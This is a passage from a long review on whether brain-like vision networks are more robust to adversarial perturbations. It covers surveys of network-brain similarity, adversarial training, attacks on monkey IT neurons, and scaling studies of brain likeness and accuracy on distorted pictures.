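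Many of the benchmarks overlap, so there are fewer than 105 independent tests. But even with only 30 independent benchmarks, the largest chance correlation across 42 networks would be about 0.35. The shape bias result is more credible than the others because Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison also linked adversarial training to shape bias. The results for V2 textures and fMRI need to be tested on networks that were not used to find them.

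### A handful of robust networks

Very few of the networks in the attack survey had adversarial training, and a few extreme cases can create a correlation that is absent from the rest. Suppose that 136 ordinary networks all score zero under attack, while eight adversarially trained ones score 50 percent and also score two standard deviations higher on some brain benchmark. The correlation across all 144 would be about 0.42, even though the benchmark does not predict robustness within either group. Using ranks instead of raw scores, as Hoak and colleagues did for individual benchmarks, lowers this only to about 0.33.

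The researchers also mapped the networks by their benchmark scores. The robust ones formed a tight cluster, while the fragile ones were spread out. Hoak and colleagues take this as evidence that certain kinds of likeness lead to robustness. But networks with similar training would probably end up close together whether or not likeness protected them. Repeating the analysis without the adversarially trained networks would show how much the result depends on them. Dapello and colleagues did this in their smaller survey of V1 predictivity, and most of the correlation remained.

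Reznik and colleagues avoided several of these problems by studying only robust networks. They took the top 24 ImageNet networks on the RobustBench leaderboard and excluded seven that were identical or closely related to those used to make their test pictures. For the other 17, they checked whether agreement with people's choices rose with the network's size, its clean accuracy or its accuracy under attacks of 4/255. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. The more robust of these networks were therefore not noticeably more human-like. But with only 17 networks, a correlation had to exceed about 0.48 to be significant even without the correction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

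### Looking for a common cause

Researchers can also use a survey to look for a third property behind both likeness and good performance. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared vision networks with human fMRI recordings. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more similar to the brain and to the most accurate network.

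All three measures were higher in networks with a lower local dimension, which is the number of directions in which a picture's nearest neighbors spread out inside the network. The distances to those neighbors give an estimate of this dimension, because doubling the search radius multiplies the number of neighbors by 2^m in m dimensions (by 2 along a line and by 4 on a flat surface). Yu and colleagues found that larger networks and more training data lower the local dimension.

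They propose that local dimension explains why accurate networks resemble the brain. But their evidence is a set of correlations, and network size or training data could explain all of them. To test the proposal, researchers would have to change local dimension while keeping size and data the same. They measured performance on ordinary pictures, so the study doesn't show whether a low local dimension protects against attacks.

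Correlations can be much stronger among networks from a single experiment. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports on 720 networks trained to recognize objects and to predict human EEG, which is electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The better a network predicted the EEG, the more robustness it gained, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. Differences between unrelated designs and training sets might hide such a link in a survey of downloaded networks, but could not do so here. However, the 720 networks are also related to one another, and a setting that made EEG training more effective could have improved both EEG prediction and robustness. Some comparison networks also became more robust, though less than the best network trained on real EEG.

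## Whether training for robustness makes networks more brain-like

Adversarial training raises shape bias, and it could also raise brain likeness. If it does, a correlation between brain likeness and robustness is weak evidence that brain likeness makes networks robust. Adversarially trained networks resemble V1 more closely and react to small changes in a picture more like the brain does, but they are no closer to later visual areas in how they sort pictures. Recordings from monkeys also suggest that the brain's neurons are less robust than most researchers had assumed.

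### A closer match to primary visual cortex

The clearest gain is in V1, where Kong and colleagues compared two ResNets with adversarially trained versions of the same designs. One comparison tested a theory by Stringer and colleagues, who had recorded from about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1. The theory concerns the principal components of the neurons' responses, which are patterns of activity ranked by how much of the variation between pictures they account for. In mouse V1, the variance falls with rank n roughly as

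variance of component n ∝ n^(−α)

with α close to 1, so the 100th component has about a hundredth of the variance of the first. If α were 0.5, it would have a tenth. The later components carry finer details of the picture, so a low α means that fine detail has a large influence on the response. According to the theory, if α is below 1, a tiny change in the picture can produce an unlimited change in the response.

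Kong and colleagues found an α of about 1 in macaque V1 too, although they had data from only 166 neurons. Adversarial training raised α throughout both networks but left it far below 1, which fits the fact that attacks can still fool such networks.

They also showed the networks striped patches and recorded which spatial frequency each unit preferred. Many units preferred the finest stripes, which few macaque neurons do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the macaque distribution, adversarial training raised ResNet50's score from 0.76 to 0.82 and ResNet18's from 0.77 to 0.79. Repeated tests of one network varied by about 0.04, so ResNet18's gain is slight. Both robust networks also predicted V1 responses better than their standard versions did. Since each robust network had the same design as its standard version, this is good evidence that robustness training itself improves the match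 to V1.

Across 40 networks, accuracy under attack correlated at 0.77 with V1 predictivity. But 14 of the 40 had been trained for robustness, and this group could account for much of the correlation. It can't explain the whole link, since most of the correlation in Dapello and colleagues' survey remained without such networks. The correlation between accuracy under attack and α was only 0.36, and it did not hold up when Kong and colleagues changed the regression they used to pick the most V1-like layer. The theory therefore explains little of the difference in robustness between designs. Kong and colleagues also mention that Nassar and colleagues made networks more robust by penalizing them for having an α other than 1, but those networks were trained only on a small set of handwritten digits.

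### No closer to monkeys' decisions

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found that training networks for robustness did not increase their similarity to brain areas V4 and IT. Their measure compares how a network and a brain would sort the same pictures, based on the activity inside each.

Suppose the task is to tell cars from planes. For each observer, the method finds the direction in its activity that best separates the two categories, then gives every picture a score along that direction. A car that the observer could almost mistake for a plane gets a score near the boundary. The decision variable correlation is the correlation between the two observers' scores, computed separately for cars and for planes. Otherwise, any two observers that could tell cars from planes would get a high correlation.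 If the correlation is 1 for cars, the same cars get the most plane-like scores from both observers.

Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation. The researchers correct for this by estimating each observer's reliability from the agreement between two halves of its neurons or units.

Qian and colleagues used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, with 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each animal. They compared these with 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and nine adversarially trained ones from the RobustBench leaderboard:

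| Observers compared | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| A monkey and an ordinary network | 0.29 |
| A monkey and an adversarially trained network | 0.27 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 0.69 |

The robust networks agreed with one another more than the monkeys did, but they were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were. The recordings come from only two animals, and the nine robust networks were not paired with ordinary versions of the same designs, as Kong and colleagues' were. A small gain from adversarial training could therefore be hidden by other differences between the two groups. (Among the ordinary networks, agreement with the monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose.)

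Qian and colleagues also question Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks agree with one another in their errors more than people do. They trace much of this agreement to the way the earlier work converted ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 16 broad ones, which gave many networks the same preference for certain answers. When they instead trained a new classifier on each network's features, agreement between networks was no longer unusually high.

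### Robust networks are not all alike

Adversarial training may not lead every network to the same solution, despite the high agreement among the nine robust networks. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using four measures of similarity. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant trend. The networks' answers to ordinary pictures agreed less as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the last layer, which turns representations into labels. Retraining that layer made the answers more alike.

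Networks can also become robust in different ways. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compares adversarially trained networks with networks that have brain-like noise in their responses. The two types represent clean and attacked pictures differently. In the noisy networks, the representations of a picture and its attacked version overlap, so later layers can't easily distinguish them. If robustness doesn't require one particular kind of representation, training for it won't necessarily produce representations like the brain's.

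### What a fitted mapping can hide

Kong and colleagues used regression to predict the neurons' responses from each network's features, while Qian and colleagues chose each observer's direction only by how well it separated the categories. A regression can make a network look more brain-like than it is. Suppose a neuron in IT responds to the curved outline of a face, and in photographs such outlines nearly always come with skin texture. A regression could then predict the neuron's response equally well from a network's outline features or its texture features. The two predictions would differ only if the texture changed and the outline stayed the same.

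If z(x) is the network's representation of picture x and w holds the weights of the regression, the model predicts that a small change δ will alter the neuron's response by

w · [z(x + δ) − z(x)]

The regression chooses w to fit responses to whole photographs, so the fit does not ensure that this difference is right. Researchers can check it by designing small changes to photographs and showing the altered photographs to an animal.

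Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. The two predicted a monkey's IT responses to natural images almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers then used each network to make pictures that should raise or lower the response by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The responses matched the robust network's predictions closely, but the ordinary network's much less so. The robust network had mostly strengthened outlines, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary one had mostly changed textures, such as fur. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can make a network more brain-like in ways that don't show up in how well it predicts responses to natural images. However, it comes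 from a short conference abstract and covers a single architecture.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* makes a similar case using only computer models of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. The models were about equally accurate on photographs, but changes too small for people to notice could push most of their predictions far outside the normal range. A change that worked on one ordinary network usually had little effect on another, while changes designed on robust networks carried over better. Larger changes designed on robust networks were also meaningful. For instance, those meant to raise the predicted response of the face area made parts of the picture look more like a face.

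These results include no new brain recordings. Adversarial training is meant to make networks less sensitive to small changes, so the stability of the robust models is expected, and it counts as brain-like only if real neurons are similarly stable. The meaningful changes provide pictures that researchers could show to people in a scanner to test this.

In monkeys, such pictures do shift neural activity largely as intended. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to make nearly invisible changes to photographs. The changes were meant to move the activity of about ten IT sites at once in a chosen direction, such as raising one site and leaving the rest alone. In tests on three monkeys, the activity moved by an average of 2.7 standard deviations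 in the intended direction, about 2.5 times as far as in unintended ones. One site that normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second reached an average of 514.

The network consistently predicted stronger and more precise effects than the neurons showed. Imperfect fitting could explain much of the gap. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey neurons with simulated ones taken from the same network, precision still fell to a fifth of what the model predicted, even when they used as many pictures for fitting as ImageNet contains. The monkey experiments show that a robust network can be accurate enough to control IT neurons, but not that an ordinary network would do worse, because the researchers did not use one to design pictures for the monkeys.

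### Evidence from human brain scans

Robust versions of CLIP also match human brain scans better than the original. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* reverses the direction of most studies. It predicts a network's representation of a picture from the brain scan, then uses the prediction to identify which picture the person was looking at. The study kept the decoding method fixed and replaced CLIP with adversarially trained versions. The best of these identified the correct picture on the first guess 13 percent more often than the original, in relative terms. Robust versions also did better on a second set of scans, where the test pictures showed kinds of objects the decoder had never seen.

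Part of this gain could arise because adversarial training makes CLIP's representations easier to predict. Brain scans miss much of the fine detail in a picture, so if the training removes fine detail from the representations, the scans will predict what remains more accurately. This would less easily explain why the robust versions also had higher representational similarity to the scans, since that comparison involves no fitting. Training CLIP further on blurred pictures, without attacks, would help to show whether losing detail is enough to produce the gain.

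*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* measures what a fitted score leaves out. It uses scans of eight people who each saw the same 515 pictures several times. For each person, it finds the dimensions of brain activity that recur when they see a picture again, then checks how many of them a model's predictions contain. Other people's brains recover about 96 percent of the leading dimension and a weighted average of 87 percent of the first ten. Some untrained networks predicted brain activity almost as accurately as trained ones but recovered much less of these dimensions.

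The study scores each network relative to a typical human brain, which would score 1. An adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for three ResNet50s trained in other ways. Its recovery also declined the least from the leading dimension to the later ones. However, the ordinary ResNet50 was trained with a newer recipe, so adversarial training was not the only difference. SigLIP, AligNet's teacher network, scored 0.93 without adversarial training, so robustness training is at most one way to improve this score. The result covers only early and middle visual areas.

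Training on noisy pictures, like adversarial training, can increase likeness. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, trained networks to recognize objects in such pictures. Ordinary networks had much more trouble than people with noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel, and less trouble with noise that formed larger blotches. After training, the networks' performance was more like people's, and they could predict how much noise a person would tolerate in a given picture. They also matched brain scans better. This supports the idea that similar experience can produce both robustness and likeness, at least for the kind of difficulty the networks were trained on.

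### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

Metamers are images that differ physically but produce the same response in a given system. Researchers can make a metamer for a network by adjusting an image's pixels until the network's response nearly matches its response to a photograph. If the network ignores the same differences that people do, a person should recognize the same object in both images.

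Klabunde and colleagues made pictures of this kind by starting from a photograph in a different category from the target. With ordinary networks, the result still looked almost exactly like the starting photograph, even though the network represented it as the target. With robust networks, parts of the target appeared. When the target was a fish, for example, its fins and texture showed up but the dark background did not.

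Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested how well people recognize metamers. Qian and colleagues summarize the outcome as a partial success. Metamers from robust networks were easier to recognize than those from ordinary networks, but a network's robustness did not by itself predict how recognizable its metamers were. This makes sense, because adversarial training penalizes a network for reacting to small changes that people ignore. A network could learn to ignore those changes and still miss the large ones that metamers expose, which people notice.

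The same distinction may explain why robust networks did well in Prince and colleagues' experiment but not in Qian and colleagues'. As Reznik and colleagues' test showed, adversarial training constrains a network's responses only to images close to its training pictures, so it does little to teach the network which of two very different cars is more plane-like.

### The dispute over brain scores

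Some researchers think that scores based on collections of photographs are poor evidence that a network is brain-like. In 2023, Bowers and colleagues objected to using such networks as models of human perception because researchers had not adequately tested them against the findings of cognitive science. They recommended changing one feature of a picture at a time and comparing how people and networks respond. This method can separate the effects of outlines and textures, which a collection of ordinary photographs can't do.

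Defenders can reply that networks sometimes pass such tests. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that changes in the energy of a stimulus, roughly the strength of its visual signal, affect people and networks in the same way. Stronger stimuli increased both the signal and its variability inside the networks, as researchers had proposed they do in people. But according to the study, the similarity may come from the stimulus itself and not from a shared mechanism, in which case any system that processes such stimuli might behave this way.

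Failures can be just as hard to interpret. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers often don't know which human functions a model should reproduce, and so can't say what would prove it wrong. For example, it is unclear whether a good model should be fooled by visual illusions. Adversarial examples raise the same difficulty. When a model reacts strongly to an image change that people can't see, researchers usually treat the reaction as unlike the brain, but until recently nobody had checked how neurons react to such changes.

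### How sensitive the brain's neurons are

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked neurons in a monkey's IT directly, searching for the small image changes that affected them most. Earlier experiments had used random noise or large changes, such as moving an object, which were unlikely to reveal those small changes.

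They defined the sensitivity of a recording site as

s(ε) = average over pictures x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

Here r is the site's response, and σ is how much that response normally varies from picture to picture. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst change of size ε shifts the response by as much as the typical difference between pictures. Dividing by σ makes neurons and network units comparable.

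Nobody can compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so the researchers fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to responses from 21 sites in the brain, used the model to design attacks, and showed the monkey the altered pictures. They added the new responses to the training data and repeated the process over six days. Between the second day and the last, the smallest attacks became 2.7 times as effective.

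Sizes here are measured in the ℓ2 norm. A change of size 1 is smaller than turning one black pixel white, which has a size of √3, or about 1.73. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each color value by about 0.7 steps out of 255. When 50 people judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, they detected changes of this size with 51 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing.

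The IT sites responded even to these changes. They were about ten times less sensitive than the units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity could be higher, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used the networks' exact gradients.

Larger changes could override a site's preferences. Some sites responded strongly to one category of object and weakly to another, such as dogs. On average, a change of about size 4 was enough to raise the response to a picture from the weak category to the level of the preferred one. At size 10, or about 7 steps per color value if spread evenly, sites fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred category. The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred category to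 a person.

In this respect, ordinary networks appear much less brain-like than robust ones. This supports the targeted-perturbation study's conclusion, but not its assumption that a change too small to see should leave the brain's response unchanged. But the figure for the neurons is only a lower limit, so a better attack could show that IT is considerably more sensitive than the robust networks.

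### Why people are hard to fool

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox, because people seem robust even though single neurons in IT are not. One explanation they suggest is that the rest of IT, or the areas that receive its output, correct the error. An attack on one site might leave most others unchanged, so it would barely affect a decision that pools many sites. If a decision gave equal weight to 100 sites and an attack shifted one of them by two standard deviations, the average would shift by only 0.02 of that site's standard deviation.

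Gaziv and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation less convincing, because they could shift several sites together. But they controlled only about ten sites, while IT has roughly 10 million neurons, and they did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in IT may lead to the same perception. In that case, the areas after IT would not respond to much of what an attacker can change. Both experiments measured the neurons' response within 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and later processing might undo some of the effect.

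The other explanation is that people are not robust, and that researchers have lacked the means to attack them. Two experiments influenced the choices of people and monkeys, but both used clearly visible changes, so they don't show that people share the networks' weakness to tiny ones. In a 2018 experiment that Guo and colleagues describe, Elsayed and colleagues attacked a group of ordinary networks and showed the resulting pictures to people for a limited time. The changes influenced people's choices among three categories. Each color value could change by up to 32 steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which allows a total change with an ℓ2 size of about 49. Yuan and colleagues affected monkeys' choices with changes of size 21 to 43. An attacker allowed changes larger than about 20 can fool people just by pasting another object into the picture.

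Robust networks may be better tools for finding human weaknesses, since the image changes they produce affect features that people use. The targeted-perturbation study cites *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which used such networks to alter people's responses to pictures. Guo and colleagues propose repeating their own method with people, using each round of answers to improve the next round of attacks. Until someone does this with perturbations of the sizes they used on neurons, nobody can say how much more robust human judgments are than the neurons behind them.

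If the brain's robustness arises after IT, even a perfect copy of IT neurons would give a network units about as sensitive as those that adversarial training already produces. Doing better would also require copying how the brain uses those neurons' signals, which the recordings from V1, V4 and IT used so far don't capture. The gains from mouse V1 fell far short of this limit, so it doesn't explain why they were small.

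## What scaling does to accuracy and to brain likeness

Most of the experiments described so far deliberately changed likeness or robustness. Over the same years, engineers made vision networks far more accurate mainly by enlarging them and training them on more pictures, without trying to make them resemble a brain. Brain likeness rose at first, but among networks that classify more than about 70 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, it leveled off, and by some measures it fell. Accuracy on distorted pictures kept rising until the best networks matched or beat people. This suggests that a network doesn't have to become more brain-like to become more robust.

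### When better classifiers stopped being better brain models

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognize objects respond to images much as neurons in monkey IT do. A network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). For some years, more accurate networks also predicted IT responses better, so neuroscientists could hope that progress in engineering would also produce better models of the brain.

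Linsley and colleagues tested this hope on newer networks. On Brain-Score, predictions of IT improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. The scores declined at higher accuracies.

The researchers found the same reversal among several hundred networks from the PyTorch Image Models library. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per picture, for which five people had spent a year labeling pictures. The accuracy of 111 networks (30 percent) fell within the human range, and four networks exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The reversal also appeared when the researchers measured accuracy on harder tests instead, including corrupted pictures and sketches, so the networks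 that handled these pictures best were not the ones that best predicted IT.

The IT recordings in this comparison came from a 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, which used 95 neurons from two monkeys, in regions of IT known for responding to faces. Unusually, each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but in many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture made a neuron fire. They then tested how well each network predicted the map for a picture left out of the fitting. A ConvNeXt with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3 percent predicted the maps as well as a ResNet with 84.9 percent. More training data, newer designs and adversarial training made no difference, although harmonization did. The accurate networks often responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces.

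Agreement with human attention maps also rose and then fell as networks became more accurate. In the 2025 comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet50 agreed most, capturing about half of the variance in maps of the regions people find useful. More accurate networks agreed less and relied more on background textures and watermarks. The ResNet50's high agreement may partly reflect the method, because the networks' maps come from gradients, and adversarial training makes gradients look more meaningful to people. But this would not explain why agreement also fell among networks without adversarial training as they became more accurate.

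### Six hundred networks trained under controlled conditions

Downloaded networks differ in many ways, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 of their own. They varied the networks' design and size and the number of training pictures, which ranged from one per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, which has pictures in 565 everyday categories. They scored each network against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and against behavior. The behavioral score measures how well a network's pattern of confusions between objects correlates with that of primates on 240 pictures.

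Two formulas summarize the results:

neural likeness: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioral likeness: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

C is the training compute (total arithmetic operations) divided by 10¹³. A score of 1 is the best that noise in the data allows. With 10¹⁹ operations, C is 10⁶ and C^(−0.16) is about 0.11, so neural likeness is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.11, or about 0.42.

| Training operations | Neural likeness | Behavioral likeness |
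|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1 |

Between the second and third rows, a hundredfold increase in compute adds only 0.03 to neural likeness but 0.15 to behavioral likeness. Neural likeness can't rise much further because its ceiling is 0.48. Behavioral likeness has no such ceiling in the formula, but it rises slowly. Each tenfold increase in compute closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap, so a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations.

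Such extrapolations are unreliable, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Their largest network needed about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to process its training pictures once. Training typically repeats this at least 100 times, and computing gradients roughly triples the number of operations, so the total was probably about 10²⁰. The third row of the table is therefore already an extrapolation.

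The predicted limit of 1 is even less certain, because curves with very different limits can fit the same data. For example, the curve S = 0.8 − 1.31 C^(−0.084) stays within 0.005 of the behavioral formula from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, but levels off at 0.8. Scores from individual networks vary far more than 0.005, so researchers could not use measurements in this range to tell the two curves apart.

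Behavioral likeness also closely tracked classification accuracy. This is partly unavoidable, since a network that can barely tell objects apart can't reproduce the few particular confusions that people and monkeys make. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that larger networks recognize objects in a more human way.

The benefit of scale was greatest for behavior, followed by the visual areas IT, V4, V2 and V1, in that order. Adding pictures helped more than adding parameters. The researchers estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is to train a network twice as large on five times as many pictures. Designs whose scores differed greatly after a little training had similar scores after a lot of training.

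Gokce and Schrimpf also briefly trained some ResNets adversarially. The networks became more brain-like, but only about as much as the curves for ordinary training predicted from the additional compute. This complicates the finding that adversarial training makes networks more V1-like, because part of such a gain may come from training longer. A fair comparison should give the ordinary network the same additional compute.

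### Eight sets of recordings, and training on them directly

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared the same collection of networks with eight datasets and found that likeness leveled off in all of them. The datasets included electrode recordings from monkeys, and human fMRI, EEG and MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Twelve networks from other sources, some trained on up to 2.2 billion pictures, followed the same curves, although the researchers had not used them to fit the formulas. This supports the plateau at scales well beyond those of the 2025 experiment.

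Gokce and colleagues then tried to get past the plateau by training networks on the recordings, alternating batches of ImageNet pictures with batches of pictures that had recorded brain responses. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, average neural likeness rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The largest gain, for ViT-L, was from 0.539 to 0.547.

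These gains were small but real. Training on shuffled recordings made likeness much worse, and training on one dataset usually improved predictions for others, even those recorded with a different method. The gains had not leveled off with the data available, so more recordings might help further. The study measured likeness and accuracy but not robustness, so it is unclear whether these gains would make a network more robust.

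The amount of data for fitting the regression mattered more than any change to the networks. For four of the eight datasets, the fitted curves reach a perfect score with unlimited recordings. The same networks could therefore score higher with more recordings, so a ceiling of 0.48 doesn't mean that today's networks capture 48 percent of what the visual cortex does. Comparisons between networks are still fair as long as each gets the same data.

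### Decline or plateau

Both research groups find that, above some level of accuracy, more accuracy adds little or no brain likeness, but they disagree about whether likeness falls. Gokce and colleagues found that likeness still rose with accuracy among the controlled networks that classified at least 40 percent of pictures correctly. The correlation was 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet.

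The choice of networks probably explains much of this difference. Linsley and colleagues used a library that includes the most accurate networks of the past decade, many trained on enormous collections of pictures. The controlled networks were trained on at most 1.4 million pictures, and many on far fewer. A correlation that starts at 40 percent accuracy also includes the range in which both groups find likeness rising with accuracy. For example, if likeness climbed steadily from 0.40 to 0.50 as accuracy went from 40 to 70 percent, then slipped to 0.48 at 80 percent, the correlation for networks spaced evenly over this range would still be about 0.9.

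Differences in the recordings are a less likely explanation. Linsley and colleagues found a decline on Brain-Score with the same IT recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf used, and also with their own maps from face-selective regions.

The measures differ too. A map of responses within the picture reveals a network's reliance on backgrounds, which a regression on whole pictures can miss. Decision variable correlation, which compares how networks and monkeys sort pictures, also fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 43 ordinary networks that Qian and colleagues tested.

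Some of the evidence for a decline is weaker than it looks. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues described the trade-off using a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and likeness. Such a front always slopes downward, even if accuracy and likeness are unrelated, because a network on it that is more accurate than another must be less brain-like, or it would beat the other on both. In the 2025 analysis, neither size, depth, architecture nor training data explained the remaining differences among the more accurate networks. This suggests that scale had stopped affecting likeness, not that it was reducing it.

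There is therefore good evidence that brain likeness plateaus as accuracy rises, but whether it declines depends on which networks are tested and how likeness is measured. Either way, likeness stops rising with accuracy among the most accurate networks, so we can check what happens to their robustness.

### Past human accuracy on distorted pictures

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on larger and more varied datasets were better at recognizing distorted pictures and behaved somewhat more like people, but still made errors on different pictures than people did. Their test, which became a standard benchmark, includes 12 distortions, such as noise and inverted colors, along with sketches, silhouettes and other unusual images. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise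 pattern meant to interrupt further processing.

Large networks have since become more accurate than people on this benchmark, but their error patterns are still far from human ones. The scores below come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026). ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and the CLIP model is a large open version of the image-and-text network.

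| Observer | Accuracy on unusual pictures | Error consistency with people | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 | 96% |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 0.26 | 87% |
| CLIP | 78% | 0.28 | 60% |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 71% | 0.31 | 99% |
| CLIP, shown blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 | 96% |

The most robust network in the table has the lowest error consistency. In the last row, Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures slightly before giving them to CLIP, without retraining it. This made its errors more human-like and raised its shape bias to the human level, but it also made the network less robust, lowering its accuracy by six percentage points. The blur removed fine detail that people can barely use in 200 milliseconds but that the network had been using to get answers right.

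This result is also relevant to the image generators with human-level shape bias. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail much as blur does. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's pictures in the same way, its shape bias rose to 91 percent and its error consistency to 0.35, higher than Imagen's. Imagen's human-like behavior may therefore come more from the small pictures than from learning to generate images.

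Accuracy and human-likeness don't match partly because unequal accuracies limit error consistency. Compared with a person who gets 72 percent of pictures right, a network that gets 95 percent right can reach at most about 0.24, and one that never errs scores 0. But the limit for a network that gets 80 percent right is about 0.78, so unequal accuracies can't explain ViT-22B's 0.26. Wolff and colleagues suspect that a machine with superhuman accuracy must rely on information people don't use. Another possibility is that it uses the same information as a person who has more than 200 milliseconds to look.

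### Distortions that networks had not seen before

Large networks might do well on noise and blur because they are trained on pictures from the internet, many of which are grainy, blurred or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older tests such as ImageNet-C therefore no longer measure how well a network handles unfamiliar distortions. They created six distortions that a network is unlikely to have seen in training. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines.

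They tested 58 vision networks and 19 people on these distortions, giving the people 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best networks far outperformed the best person on three distortions: stickers, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. On the other three, people and networks did about equally well, although people beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Comparing the best performers on each distortion slightly favors the networks because there were more of them, but that can't explain the wide gaps on the first three.

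Error consistency between people and individual networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as Geirhos and colleagues had found with older networks. The best networks were much more robust than the older ones, but there was no sign that their errors were more like people's. Li and colleagues think that these networks combine several strategies, probably including the use of background pixels, so a distortion that spoils one clue leaves others intact. A network could therefore be robust because it isn't limited to the clues people prefer.

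The evidence is less clear for changes of style, such as sketches and paintings. Li and colleagues cite work showing that common tests of such changes overlap with the internet pictures used to train large networks. A network may therefore score well on paintings because it was trained on many of them, rather than because it can generalize from photographs.

Current AI models that process both images and text can also be more accurate than people while behaving unlike them. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults at telling real portraits from generated ones, which are a new kind of image rather than distorted photos. In June 2026, no model surpassed adults in their twenties and thirties. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had. But some models were biased toward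 one answer to a degree never seen in people, and the models' confidence was mostly a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Deliberate attacks

Scale has helped much less against deliberate attacks. None of these scaling studies tested attacks optimized against the networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses "attacks" to mean random perturbations, masks, altered objects, common corruptions and changes of style. Across 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, a tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate of these attacks by an average of 3.2 percent, and the same increase in network size reduced it by 13.4 percent.

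Even these results fit poorly with the idea that brain likeness drives robustness. Robustness improved more with network size than with the amount of training data, while Gokce and Schrimpf found that brain likeness improved more with data. If brain likeness made large networks robust, the same factor should have helped most with both. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 36 networks also differed in design and training method. Some networks trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on much more data.

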